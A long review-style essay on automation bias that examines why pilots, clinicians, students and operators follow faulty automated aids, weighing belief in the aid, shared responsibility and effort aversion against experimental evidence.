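In the worked example, the person reaches an answer and then compares it with the aid's. Advice can also influence which facts people look for and which options they consider before they reach an answer.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots who had to reroute an aircraft in flight because of problems such as bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They had maps, current weather and a one-hour forecast, and ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool.

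In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on the map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. In the second version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that stayed within them. The third version kept these features and also suggested a new route automatically as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original.

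Each pilot worked through the same four cases, and Layton and colleagues designed the third so that the computer would suggest a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, whereas pilots know that storms do not always go where forecasters expect. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots who saw the suggestion at the start would be less likely to use this knowledge to reject it.

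The pilots' behaviour in the first case shows how this could happen. One pilot with the simplest version looked at the weather and decided he had to go north or south around the storm. While sketching the southern route, he remarked that the storm might move further south than forecast, and he adjusted the route to allow for it. A pilot with the automatic version instead began by evaluating the route the computer had already drawn. These are only two people, and the automatic suggestion in this case was reasonable. But the first pilot considered, without prompting, the uncertainty that the computer left out.

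*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results for three versions of a flight-planning tool with 30 pilots, probably the same ones, and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. When the computer made a suggestion early in a person's work on the problem, it influenced how that person assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

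The results are hard to attribute to inexperience, because Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done. Heavy workload is also an unlikely cause, because the session lasted three hours and about half of it was training, which left roughly 20 minutes for each case.

An early suggestion saves the work of inventing a route, so effort aversion could explain part of the effect. The best comparison is between the second and third versions of the tool, because both could produce a route with little work from the pilot. They differed mainly in whether the pilot looked at the problem before seeing the computer's route. One pilot using the second version had already decided to go north when he asked the computer for a route, so the computer's route could confirm his plan but was not the source of it. The comparison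 is imperfect because pilots who set their own limits also had to think about how much turbulence and rain they would accept.

The two alien puzzle experiments found a similar pattern. Without timers, participants matched flawed advice more often when it came with the puzzle than when it came after their own answer, although the difference was small in the second experiment. The students' false memories of the nitrogen reading may be another example, if seeing the diagnosis first influenced what they thought the reading showed.

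If advice changes how people reason, telling them to think harder may not help much. A pilot can spend 20 minutes comparing fuel, time and turbulence for a suggested route and never ask whether the forecast is right. The pilot has made an effort, but only on the questions that the suggestion raised.

### A missing prompt as a sign of health

An aid can also influence people when it gives no output. Readers of mammograms may miss cancers that the aid didn't mark because they search unmarked areas less carefully. But Alberdi and colleagues argued in 2009 that readers may also take the lack of a mark as evidence that the tissue is healthy.

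Suppose a reader thinks a certain kind of shadow has a 30% chance of being cancer. The software marks 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless shadows. Among 1,000 such shadows, it will leave 60 of the 300 cancers and 560 of the 700 harmless shadows unmarked. An unmarked shadow therefore has about a 10% chance of being cancer. If the reader orders further tests whenever the chance is above 15%, the missing mark will change the decision, even though the reader has searched as thoroughly as they would without the software.

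This inference depends on the 80% figure applying to this shadow. Software may find obvious cancers easily and often miss faint ones. If it marks only 40% of cancers that are as faint as this shadow, 180 of the 300 will be unmarked. The chance of cancer in an unmarked shadow is then about 24%, so the reader should order the tests. Someone who knows only the software's overall performance can easily give too much weight to a missing mark on a faint shadow, where it is the weakest evidence against cancer.

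This explanation gives omission and commission errors a similar cause. People believe there is a problem because the aid gives a false alert, or believe there isn't one because it gives no alert. The medical students may have concluded that a dangerous medicine was safe when they saw no warning about it, particularly if they were only slightly uneasy about it.

The error rates alone cannot show whether readers made this inference or searched less. Researchers could test for the inference by asking readers to list every suspicious area before seeing the software's marks. If readers then dropped unmarked areas from their lists, they would be treating the missing mark as evidence. But making a list first would also prevent them from searching less because of the software, so the test could show that the inference occurs but not how many errors it causes in normal use. Researchers would also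 need to track readers' eye movements during normal use to estimate that number.

### Overrated machines

People make avoidable errors when they overrate an aid and believe it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) tested this with nearly 275 students in three experiments on detecting targets in pictures. The students' own reports showed a bias towards automated aids over human ones, but in practice they tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to disregard useful help from a machine than from a person.

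A high opinion of machines therefore does not always lead people to follow them. The undergraduates in the flight experiment, by contrast, often followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They also knew that the other instruments were always accurate, so an inflated opinion of the aid cannot explain why so many followed its wrong directives.

The effect of seeing an aid fail is better evidence that people believe the aid. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen one failure were much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. The first failure made another seem more likely without making checking any easier. The feedback in the chatbot experiments may have worked partly in the same way.

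The sleep-loss experiment is harder to explain by belief in the aid. People who know they are tired should trust their own judgement less and so give more weight to an aid whose reliability has not changed. In the worked example, if the person's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, the odds in favour of the aid rise from 3:1 to 6:1. Yet the sleepy students in Berlin checked more and followed the wrong diagnosis less often. They may have thought that looking at the readings would make up for their tiredness, which would be a belief about checking rather than about the aid.

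### Shared responsibility

Skitka and her colleagues suggest that people treat the computer as a team member, which could mean two things. One is that people feel less responsible for the result when someone or something else shares the work, so they try less hard, as people often do in groups. This explanation also relies on reduced effort, so it does not compete with effort aversion. Sharing the blame lowers *L*, how much a person minds an error, and so makes a check seem less worthwhile.

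The other possibility is that people believe checking is the aid's job. An office worker who leaves spelling to the spell checker may work hard on the rest of a letter. This belief about how the work is divided can lead to omission errors even in people who are generally willing to make an effort. It is a poor explanation for the medical students, though, because the researchers had told them to always double-check.

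Skitka and her colleagues also found that students working in pairs were just as likely as students working alone to make both kinds of error. Students in this experiment missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each had a 31% chance of missing an event and watched independently, both would miss it only about 10% of the time. The second person therefore added much less protection than an independent observer would have.

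The error rates may have been equal because each student relied on the other as well as on the computer. But they could also be equal if partners divided the displays and so watched different things, or if an event that is hard for one person to notice is also hard for the other. The equal rates are therefore consistent with shared responsibility but not strong evidence for it.

Making people accountable should counteract a loss of responsibility. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues, but this result is inconclusive because professional pilots may already feel fully responsible for the aircraft, even in a simulator.

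### What belief leaves unexplained

Belief in the aid explains why someone would follow it when they have no better evidence. It explains less well why someone would follow it when they could settle the question by opening one more reading. In the worked example, the person's own answer is right only 75% of the time, so it never gives a good enough reason to overrule the aid. A reading that is always right and easy to understand would remove all 100 of the remaining errors. If consulting it took no time or effort, anyone who cared about the answer and thought there was even a small chance that the aid was wrong would have reason to look.

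People might still decline to look if it seemed pointless, either because they were certain that the aid was right or because they doubted that they could interpret the reading better than the aid could. The second reason may apply to Clegg and colleagues' participants, who had little training and gained nothing from their extra checks. It applies less well to the medical students, whom the researchers had told to trust the drug reference over the alerts.

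In a paper on driver assistance systems, Inagaki and Itoh (2013) distinguish overtrust, which concerns how a driver diagnoses the situation, from overreliance, which concerns which action the driver selects. Overreliance depends partly on the benefits the driver expects and the time available to intervene. A driver may know that an automatic braking system can fail and still look away from the road because doing so has some benefit. Evidence that people rely on an aid too much is therefore not enough to show that they trust it too much.

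The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones made a similar proposal in 2012. According to Aerossurance, she recommended replacing the word "complacency" with two ideas, how people perceive a risk and how much risk they tolerate. In her account, operators weigh the work they save by monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. A mistaken belief can make that risk look smaller, but operators take it to save work.

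A near miss on a British railway shows how closely belief and the wish to avoid work can be connected. Track workers had walked back from their site safely without having the line closed to trains, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. The first walk gave them a weak reason to believe the second would be safe, but that belief mattered only because they preferred not to arrange a line closure.

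The experiments on automation bias offer little direct evidence that people knowingly side with an aid against a decisive reading. Only one student in the recall test by Manzey and colleagues had clearly done so. If belief worked mainly by outweighing contrary evidence, more of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis should have remembered that evidence and explained why they had rejected it. Belief may instead have acted earlier, making some students less inclined to open a reading and others more likely to see what they expected.

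The airline pilots' decision to shut down an engine after a false fire message is especially hard to explain by belief alone, because they understood that, in general, one such message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Perhaps they believed it in the moment, or falsely remembered seeing other signs of fire. Otherwise, something must have made checking the other indicators seem not worth the effort.

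## The argument that checking is costly even without load

Effort aversion would explain why so many errors remain when people have time and energy to spare, because removing other tasks and deadlines does not make people more willing to check. But this claim needs evidence from fields other than automation research, because knowing that someone skipped a check does not establish why they did.

### Choosing the easier of two tasks

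Psychologists have known since at least the 1940s that people and animals tend to choose whichever of two physical tasks takes less effort when the rewards are equal. Many assumed the same was true of thinking. As far as Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this directly before they did in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

In their first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour usually stayed the same from one card to the next in one deck, but changed nine times out of ten in the other, so people using that deck had to keep switching questions, which takes more mental control than repeating one. The researchers did not tell people about this difference and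 let them choose either deck whenever they liked.

On average, people chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to expect the easier deck to let them finish earlier. They were not simply avoiding mistakes either, because the 14 people who made errors at a higher rate with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had never noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time.

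Another of the experiments more closely resembles checking an aid. Sixteen people saw subtraction problems with the answers filled in, half of them wrong by one or two, and had to say whether each answer was correct. They could draw from problems that required carrying a digit or from problems that did not. They chose the problems without carrying, which were easier to verify, 73% of the time, even though each run lasted five minutes regardless of their choices.

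Problems without carrying also took less time, about 1.2 seconds instead of 2.0, so people may have wanted quick answers rather than easy ones. Kool and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a game in which players either filled or cleared a board of squares. The correct key depended on the colour of the squares, and switching from filling to clearing reversed the rule. Sometimes the board changed mid-game so that the opposite goal was closer. Players then stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time, but they chose the slower goal only 34% of the time at the start of a game, when they had no plan to abandon. They seem to have accepted a longer game to avoid rethinking the keys, although Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the old rule may simply have lingered in players' minds.

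The basic preference is easy to reproduce. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), which doesn't fit the view that effort avoidance is a sign of limited ability. But in a small experiment by Kool and colleagues, people who lost more time when switching between questions avoided switching more. Both results could be right if people with higher IQs discover sooner which option is easier, and people who find switching hard have more reason to avoid it.

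Not everyone prefers easy work. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were fairly indifferent between two similar levels of demand, and some preferred the harder one. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred the easy task, but some chose the difficult one more often as the reward increased. How much the difficult task slowed a person down predicted this. A few people in the first experiments by Kool and colleagues also seemed to seek out difficulty, but no strong preference for it appeared once the researchers kept changing the look and position of the options, so those people may just have liked a particular colour or side.

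These experiments meet most of the low-load conditions, since people did one thing at a time at their own speed. Their weakness as evidence about automation bias is that the two options offered the same reward. When nothing depends on the choice, even a faint dislike of effort can decide it. A medical student who looks up a drug may prevent a serious mistake, so a faint dislike of effort would not be enough to explain skipping the lookup.

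### The price of mental effort

A better measure of the dislike is how much money people will give up to avoid the work. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, estimated this with a memory task called the *N*-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each matches the letter shown *N* places earlier. The 1-back is fairly easy, and the 4-back is hard.

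After practising every level, 25 younger and 25 older adults chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for a smaller payment, which started at $1. The smaller payment went up each time a person chose the harder level and down each time they chose the 1-back, until the two offers seemed about equally good. Younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back about as much as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they were willing to give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Older adults were willing to give up $1.60.

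All the levels took the same time, and the researchers told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on their scores. Participants still valued harder levels less after the analysis controlled for their accuracy and speed, so it is unlikely that they were only avoiding errors. But they also rated the harder levels as more frustrating, and adjusting for accuracy does not account for how unpleasant it is to feel that one is doing badly.

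The prices varied widely, with some people always choosing the easier task and others always choosing the harder one. The method could not show whether anyone positively preferred hard work, because it never offered less money for the harder level than for the easier one.

These prices do not transfer directly to checking an aid, because the *N*-back was a high-load task. It allowed 1.5 seconds to respond to each letter, and the 4-back strains most people's memory. The experiment shows that people will give up money to avoid load. The card experiments show that people avoid mental work even at their own pace, but not how much money they would give up to avoid it. Neither kind of experiment establishes that a few unhurried look-ups in a drug reference are unpleasant enough to explain the medical students' errors.

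In the inequality *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, *L* is how much a person minds the error and *c* is how much they mind the mental effort of checking. A second experiment by Westbrook and colleagues suggests that *c* may rise with *L*. If avoiding the 3-back were worth a fixed amount, people should have given up the same sum whether the harder task paid $1 or $5. They gave up $0.40 of the $1 and $1.93 of the $5, about 40% of each. If *c* grew in proportion to *L*, raising the stakes would do little to make people check. But people may simply compare offers as percentages, and it isn't clear that a doctor thinks about harm to a patient that way.

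How people frame the stakes can also affect how much effort they make. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, people were more willing to do demanding levels of the *N*-back to avoid losing money than to gain it. Someone who sees a check as preventing harm may therefore do it more readily than someone who sees it as a way to get one more answer right.

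### Effort as the loss of something better

Mental work could be costly for two reasons. It may be unpleasant regardless of what else a person could be doing, which is an intrinsic cost, or it may keep them from doing something better with their mind, which is an opportunity cost. The distinction matters for single-task experiments because people with only one assigned task can still use their attention for other things.

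Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite research suggesting that exerting mental control is intrinsically costly or aversive, and that people do it reliably only when they have an incentive. *Bumpy ride ahead* cites studies in which people who expected mental effort showed a physical sign of dislike, activity in the muscle used for frowning. It also cites a study by Vogel and colleagues in which people accepted pain to avoid upcoming mental effort. These studies recorded bodily reactions and choices, so they don't show whether people consciously find the expected effort unpleasant.

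Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity-cost explanation in 2013. *When do we experience effort?* describes it as the view that the feeling of effort signals what people give up by continuing with a task instead of using the same mental processes for something else. The paper rejects this account of the feeling, but people could still avoid work because of what they would give up by doing it.

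The most useful example for automation bias in *Feeling the force* is daydreaming, which the paper describes as immediately rewarding and available at any time. An easy task leaves more attention free for it than a demanding one. On this theory, even a student with one prescription to check and nothing else to do gives up some daydreaming to check it.

Checking can also keep participants from finishing early. Each medical student prescribed 28 medicines with an aid that could be wrong. If looking up one medicine took 30 seconds, looking up all 28 would add 14 minutes to a session that otherwise lasted a little over half an hour.

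The card experiments removed this benefit by fixing the length of the session, and people still avoided the harder deck. That weakens the idea that they merely wanted to leave sooner, but it does not show whether they disliked the effort or wanted to daydream, because the easier deck also left more attention free. Researchers could test the opportunity-cost theory by keeping everyone for an hour and varying what they can do after finishing. If the theory is right, people who could watch a film should check less than people who had to sit in an empty room. If people avoided checking only because they disliked the effort itself, both groups should check equally often.

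The theory also predicts that people will put in less effort as they go on working for a fixed reward. The life-support experiments provide little support for this prediction, because students did not make more errors as the session went on. Many of them presumably wanted to do well, though, and people may daydream less during an interesting simulation than during a dull one.

Both kinds of cost can operate alongside limits on capacity. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy costs, opportunity costs and limits on how much the mind can process at once in a single explanation. The processing limits resemble the limited-capacity version. A busy doctor might skip one check because they have no capacity left for it and another because it would be tedious.

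If pilots neglect an aided task because their other tasks need the attention, they should do better on those other tasks. In a 2001 study by Mosier and colleagues, flight crews who gave less attention to the aided task did not do better on the others. Reviewers have read this as support for effort aversion, since the pilots apparently did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The undergraduates in the earlier flight experiment also tracked their target no better when they had an aid.

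The crew result has other possible explanations. The remaining tasks may already have been going as well as they could, so extra attention would have made no visible difference. Pilots may have used the attention for something that nobody scored. Or their attention may have drifted, without any preference for less work. The result counts against the idea that people efficiently move attention from a reliable aid to more urgent work, but it cannot show whether the pilots chose to save effort or their attention lapsed.

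### Why a diagnosis is harder to check than a gauge

If people avoid effort, they should make more errors where checking takes more work, so verification complexity matters to the argument. When a gauge has a marked red zone, one reading shows whether an automated monitor has missed a problem. To check a diagnosis, a person may have to collect several readings, know what each would look like if the diagnosis were right, and rule out other faults that produce similar readings. Verification complexity differs from difficulty in the usual sense, which is how many people get the answer right. Looking up eight medicines may be a lot of work even if every student can do it.

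The idea would explain why Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single-task diagnosis but rarely in single-task monitoring. When watching a display is a person's only job, checking it again takes almost no effort. Checking a diagnosis takes just as many steps when the person has no other job, so most of the effort remains.

A defender of limited capacity can use the same idea, and Lyell and Coiera's advice to consider reducing cognitive load would suit either version. The two versions predict different things when people set their own pace, because people can then divide a long check into short steps. Looking up eight medicines one at a time needs no more capacity at any moment than looking up one, but it is about eight times the work. The effort-aversion version predicts that people will skip a long series of easy steps, while the limited-capacity version predicts trouble only with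 steps that demand a lot at once, such as comparing five readings from memory.

Evidence within single experiments is mixed. Students in the life-support simulation skipped more checks when faults were complex, but the medical students did not miss dangerous medicines more often on longer lists when the aid was wrong. If they had already decided that checking three medicines was not worthwhile, they would have made few checks even on a short list, so a longer one could not have reduced their checking much.

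The effort of checking depends on more than the number of steps. The undergraduates in the flight experiment could reject a wrong directive after one look at an instrument, but that look interrupted the joystick task. A check can be demanding because it interrupts other work, however simple it is, or because it is complex, even if the person has nothing else to do.

### When extra load makes no difference

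The inequality shows why adding load need not produce more of these errors, even if effort explains them. Suppose that a check has a 0.9 chance of revealing an error (*d* = 0.9), that the person minds an error as much as 100 units of mental effort (*L* = 100), and that checking takes 2 units of effort without load and 5 with it. The expected gain from a check is then 90 × *p*, where *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong.

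| Chance that the aid is wrong | Expected gain from checking | Without load (cost 2) | With load (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8 | Skips the check | Skips the check |
| 0.04 | 3.6 | Checks | Skips the check |
| 0.20 | 18 | Checks | Checks |

Load more than doubles the effort of checking in every row, but it changes what the person does only in the middle one. Checking isn't worth the effort even without load if the person thinks the aid has a 0.02 chance of being wrong, and is worth it even under load if they think the chance is 0.20. The thresholds are 2 ÷ 90 without load and 5 ÷ 90 with it, so load changes the decision only for someone who thinks the aid is wrong between about once in 45 cases and once in 18.

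The same figures show why people might make so few monitoring errors when they have no other tasks. If a glance at a gauge costs only 0.1 units, it is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the automation fails twice in a thousand cases, because the expected gain is 0.18 units. If a joystick task raises the cost to 2 units, the same person stops looking.

A null effect of load therefore does not refute effort aversion. The interruptions and longer lists in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did not increase automation bias, but students who thought the alerts were nearly always right could have skipped checks in every type of scenario. An error may also have seemed less serious because the patients were fictional. If this lowered *L* from 100 to 10, a student who expected one alert in five to be wrong would gain only 1.8 from a check, less than the 2 it takes in effort, and would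 skip it even without load.

People differ in how far they trust an aid and how much they dislike checking it, so load will usually change whether some members of a group check. Of 100 people, for example, 50 might trust the aid too much to check under either condition, 40 might distrust it enough to check under both, and the other 10 might check only without load. Load would then raise the number who skip the check from 50 to 60. An experiment with separate groups would need nearly 400 people in each to have a good chance of detecting that difference, though fewer if the same people worked under both conditions. A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about effort aversion, while one from a very large experiment would mean that few people were near the point where the effort of checking determines whether they check.

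The rule can also be tested. Researchers could give people aids that are wrong in, for example, 1%, 4% or 20% of cases, let them learn these rates, and vary the load. If the effort of checking determines whether people check, load should have its largest effect at some intermediate error rate and much less at the extremes. If load instead leaves people unable to check, it should reduce checking even when the aid is often wrong, because people who know that a check is worthwhile may still lack the capacity to do it.

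### Measuring the cost separately

The flexibility that protects effort aversion from null results also leaves it open to a charge of circularity. When a person skips a check, an observer concludes that it required too much effort, but the only evidence for this is that the person skipped it. On this reasoning, every skipped check confirms the explanation, and no completed check can contradict it, because a completed check must have required little enough effort. The problem is worse because, if the effort seems too small to explain an error, the observer can suppose that the person trusted the aid more or cared less about the outcome.

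The problem also arises in research on cognitive effort more broadly. Westbrook and Braver (2015), in *Cognitive effort*, noted that researchers had no agreed definition of cognitive effort that specified how to measure it. Westbrook and colleagues had earlier criticised similar circular reasoning, in which researchers treat worse performance or a stronger bodily response as a sign of effort because it occurs when a task is more demanding. They proposed measuring effort by how much a task's demands reduce the value of being paid to do it.

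A price for checking is also inferred from a choice, so using it to explain an error is circular unless researchers measure it separately from that error. They could first have medical students look up drugs with no alerts present and find the smallest payment each student would accept to do another look-up. Later, the same students would prescribe with an aid that is sometimes wrong. The researchers would fix the penalty for an error, ask the students how often they expected the aid to be wrong, and record which checks they made.

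Suppose a student wants 20 cents for each look-up, an error costs $2, and a look-up reveals an error 90% of the time. Checking is then worthwhile if the student thinks the chance of an error is above about 11% (0.20 ÷ 1.80). If many students put the chance at 20% and still skipped the check, effort aversion would be a poor explanation of their errors, because the check would save them 36 cents on average, more than the 20 cents they wanted for doing it. The explanation would also be weakened if students who wanted 50 cents checked as often as those who wanted 5, given the same stakes and the same opinion of the aid.

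Ratings of effort are a less reliable guide to how much people want to avoid a task. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated a working-memory task as both effortful and uncomfortable, but during the task their effort ratings tended to fall while their discomfort ratings tended to rise. Discomfort ratings predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task, but effort ratings did not. Researchers who want to predict when people will skip checks should therefore ask how unpleasant checking is, not only how hard people are working.

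Brain activity may provide a measure of cost that does not depend on what people say. McGuire and Botvinick (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs*, scanned people's brains to study how they register the cost of demanding decisions. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports their finding that people whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for mental control, was more active during a task were more likely to avoid it later. But this activity could reflect how hard people were trying or how difficult they found the task, rather than the cost itself.

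Each measure has weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine several. In a study of choices between risky options, da Silva Castanheira et al. (2026) combined people's ratings of effort, their preferences and changes in their pupil size. A similar study of aided decisions could take all three measures while people check information without an aid, then test whether the people who find checking most costly are the ones who later follow an aid's mistakes. The Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking, would be quicker to use but probably too crude. In the first experiment by Westbrook and colleagues, the prices that people put on effort accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their Need for Cognition scores.

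Separate measurement would also show whether effort aversion can explain the sleep-loss result. It can do so only if the tired students minded the effort of checking less than they would have by day. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they would want to be paid for an extra check, once after a night's sleep and once after a night without any. If people wanted more money after the sleepless night but still checked more, effort aversion could not explain the change, and the researchers would have to look at how much the students trusted their own judgement or feared making a mistake.

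## Whether easier checking prevents the errors

If people follow a wrong aid to save the effort of checking it, they should have checked less than the people who catch its mistakes. They should also make fewer errors when checking is easier or an error matters more to them. Researchers have good records of how much people checked, and the people who erred had usually checked less. But people who trusted the aid or had stopped paying attention would also have checked less. More useful evidence comes from experiments that varied what people knew about the aid's failures, how responsible they felt, or how easily they could see the contradicting information.

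### How much people had checked

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used the life-support simulation in which students repair faults with an automated aid. Their 24 engineering students learned to find and repair faults by hand in one four-hour session. In another session, they learned to use the aid and then worked with it for 100 minutes. The aid raised the alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. It missed two of the 14 faults in those 100 minutes and misdiagnosed the last one.

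The researchers excluded one student for ignoring the instructions. Of the other 23, 17 (74%) ordered the wrong repair. On the first nine faults, these 17 had opened an average of 49% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis, compared with 89% for the students who later caught the mistake. The aid had been right about all nine, so the careful students were already checking more before any reading contradicted it.

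When the diagnosis was wrong, about 80% of the students who erred had not finished checking it. The rest had opened everything they needed to check it, as had 11 of the 18 who erred in the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

In an earlier experiment with 24 people and a similar task, about 21% followed a false diagnosis, and they too had checked less than the others. Part of the gap between 21% and 74% may be due to training, because some participants in the earlier experiment had already seen the aid give false diagnoses. Training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even if all five people who erred had come from an untrained group of 12, that group's error rate would have been only 42%. With samples this small, chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

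Neither experiment shows what people do when they have only one task. Bahner's students had side tasks like those in the sleep-loss experiment. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had no side tasks, and the software logged when they opened the drug reference and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* analyses these logs, excluding scenarios in which the students were interrupted.

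Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the faulty aid gave no warning about it than when they had no aid. About as many opened it with a working aid as with none, presumably because the alert prompted some of them to check the reference. In scenarios where students opened the reference, those with an aid also spent less of their time reading, at 27% with the faulty aid and 18% with the working one, compared with 34% without an aid.

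Students who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time reading, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. In a simple scenario of median length, the difference is about six seconds. The gap was somewhat larger for false alerts. Students who obeyed them spent 23.6% of their time reading, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error.

The six extra seconds of reading may be a result of catching the problem rather than a cause, since a student who sees a warning in the reference has a reason to read on. The percentages are also a flawed measure of checking, because a student who gets an alert has to deal with it, which lengthens the task and lowers the share of time spent reading even if the student reads just as much.

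Many students prescribed the dangerous medicine even after opening its entry. Of those who opened it, 35% made this error with no aid and 46% with the faulty aid. The faulty aid added 11 percentage points to the error rate among these students, but about 30 points among students overall. Most of the harm seems to be linked to not opening the entry, but the students who opened it may already have been more careful or better informed.

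Students read each entry more briefly when the list of medicines was longer. Reading took up 33.6% of the time in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. At the median times, that is about 55 seconds for three medicines (18 seconds each) and 63 seconds for eight (8 seconds each). These figures are rough because the medians include scenarios in which students read nothing, but they suggest that students were willing to do a fairly fixed amount of reading. This fits effort aversion better than the error rates do, since errors with the faulty aid did not rise in the complex scenarios.

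### Why the records cannot separate effort from trust

A student who thinks the alerts are almost never wrong and a student who finds the drug reference tedious may leave identical logs, because both skip the check and follow the faulty aid. Trust and effort may also influence each other. People who dislike checking may persuade themselves that the aid is reliable, and people who check rarely will seldom discover that it isn't. A questionnaire on trust would not fully solve this problem, because it would not show whether the trust or the reluctance to check came first.

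Differences between students could also produce the correlation. A conscientious student may both read more and think harder about what the entry means, in which case making a less conscientious student open the same entry would help less than the correlation suggests. Stable differences between students accounted for about 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading. The rest was variation within students or noise, so a general tendency to be careful or lazy is at most part of the explanation.

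### Seeing the aid fail

Half of the students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues had seen the aid miss two of ten faults during training. The others had only heard that it could fail. When the aid reported no problem, the students who had seen it fail monitored the system more closely, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. They were also less likely to overlook the first fault that the aid missed in the main session, with 18% overlooking it compared with 80% of the others.

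One miss removed most of this difference. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the rates were 18% and 22%. Judging from the percentages, each group had only about ten students, but a drop from 80% to 22% is too large to dismiss.

The same training did not help people catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally little, and about equal shares of them followed the false one at the end. By then, everyone had worked through two faults that the aid had missed, the second just before the false diagnosis. In the earlier experiment, people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

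These results are further evidence that people's beliefs about the aid affect how much they check. They are also compatible with effort aversion, since checking seems more worthwhile when the aid seems less reliable.

The results fit less well with the idea that a failure simply makes people more alert, because more alert people should have looked more carefully at everything, including the diagnoses. If some people were generally unwilling to make an effort, students who made one kind of error should also have been more likely to make the other, but they weren't. With 23 students, though, only a strong link would have shown up.

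### Reminders, warnings and responsibility

If people intend to check but forget, a reminder should help. Skitka tested this in the experiment with 144 students who worked on the simulated flight task alone or in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid. The reminder made no difference to either kind of error.

Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid against the other instruments, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, but was taught as well what omission and commission errors are and that people tend to rely too much on such aids. Out of six wrong directives, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the training about errors significantly reduced the number of wrong directives followed, and it did not reduce the number of missed events.

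Students could check a directive with one look and had been told very clearly to do so, so neither forgetting nor ignorance of the rule explains most of the errors. Learning about the errors may have worked by making students think they were likely to make them too. It may also have shown them what the researchers were looking for. Because the students also had a joystick to control, the experiment cannot show whether a reminder would work on people who have nothing else to do.

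Making people accountable for accuracy gives them more to lose from an error without making the aid worse or checking easier. In a 181-person experiment reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, people who were accountable for the accuracy of their responses checked the aid more and made fewer errors of both kinds. This supports effort aversion, because people who followed the aid only because they were sure it was right would have had no more reason to check it when held accountable. But accountability can also change people's beliefs about the aid by suggesting that it needs watching.

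The result has been hard to repeat, since Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes experiments with students and commercial pilots in which people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the experiment with commercial pilots may well be the one Mosier and colleagues ran, and the researchers did not assign who felt accountable.

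*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning with an appeal to responsibility in a hiring task. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. They believed the ratings were automatic, but the researchers had built three mistakes into each set. Two applicants received high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one received a low rating because the dashboard had failed to recognise an academic title. Because the researchers planted these mistakes, the result does not depend on how good hiring software was in 2023.

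Participants could all see the ratings on the first page, but to find the mistakes they had to open an applicant's profile, which linked to more detailed pages and to the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked.

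| | Control group | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some measures of checking but did not significantly improve participants' choices. Still, participants who read it rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. The message about responsibility changed neither checking nor choices, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible.

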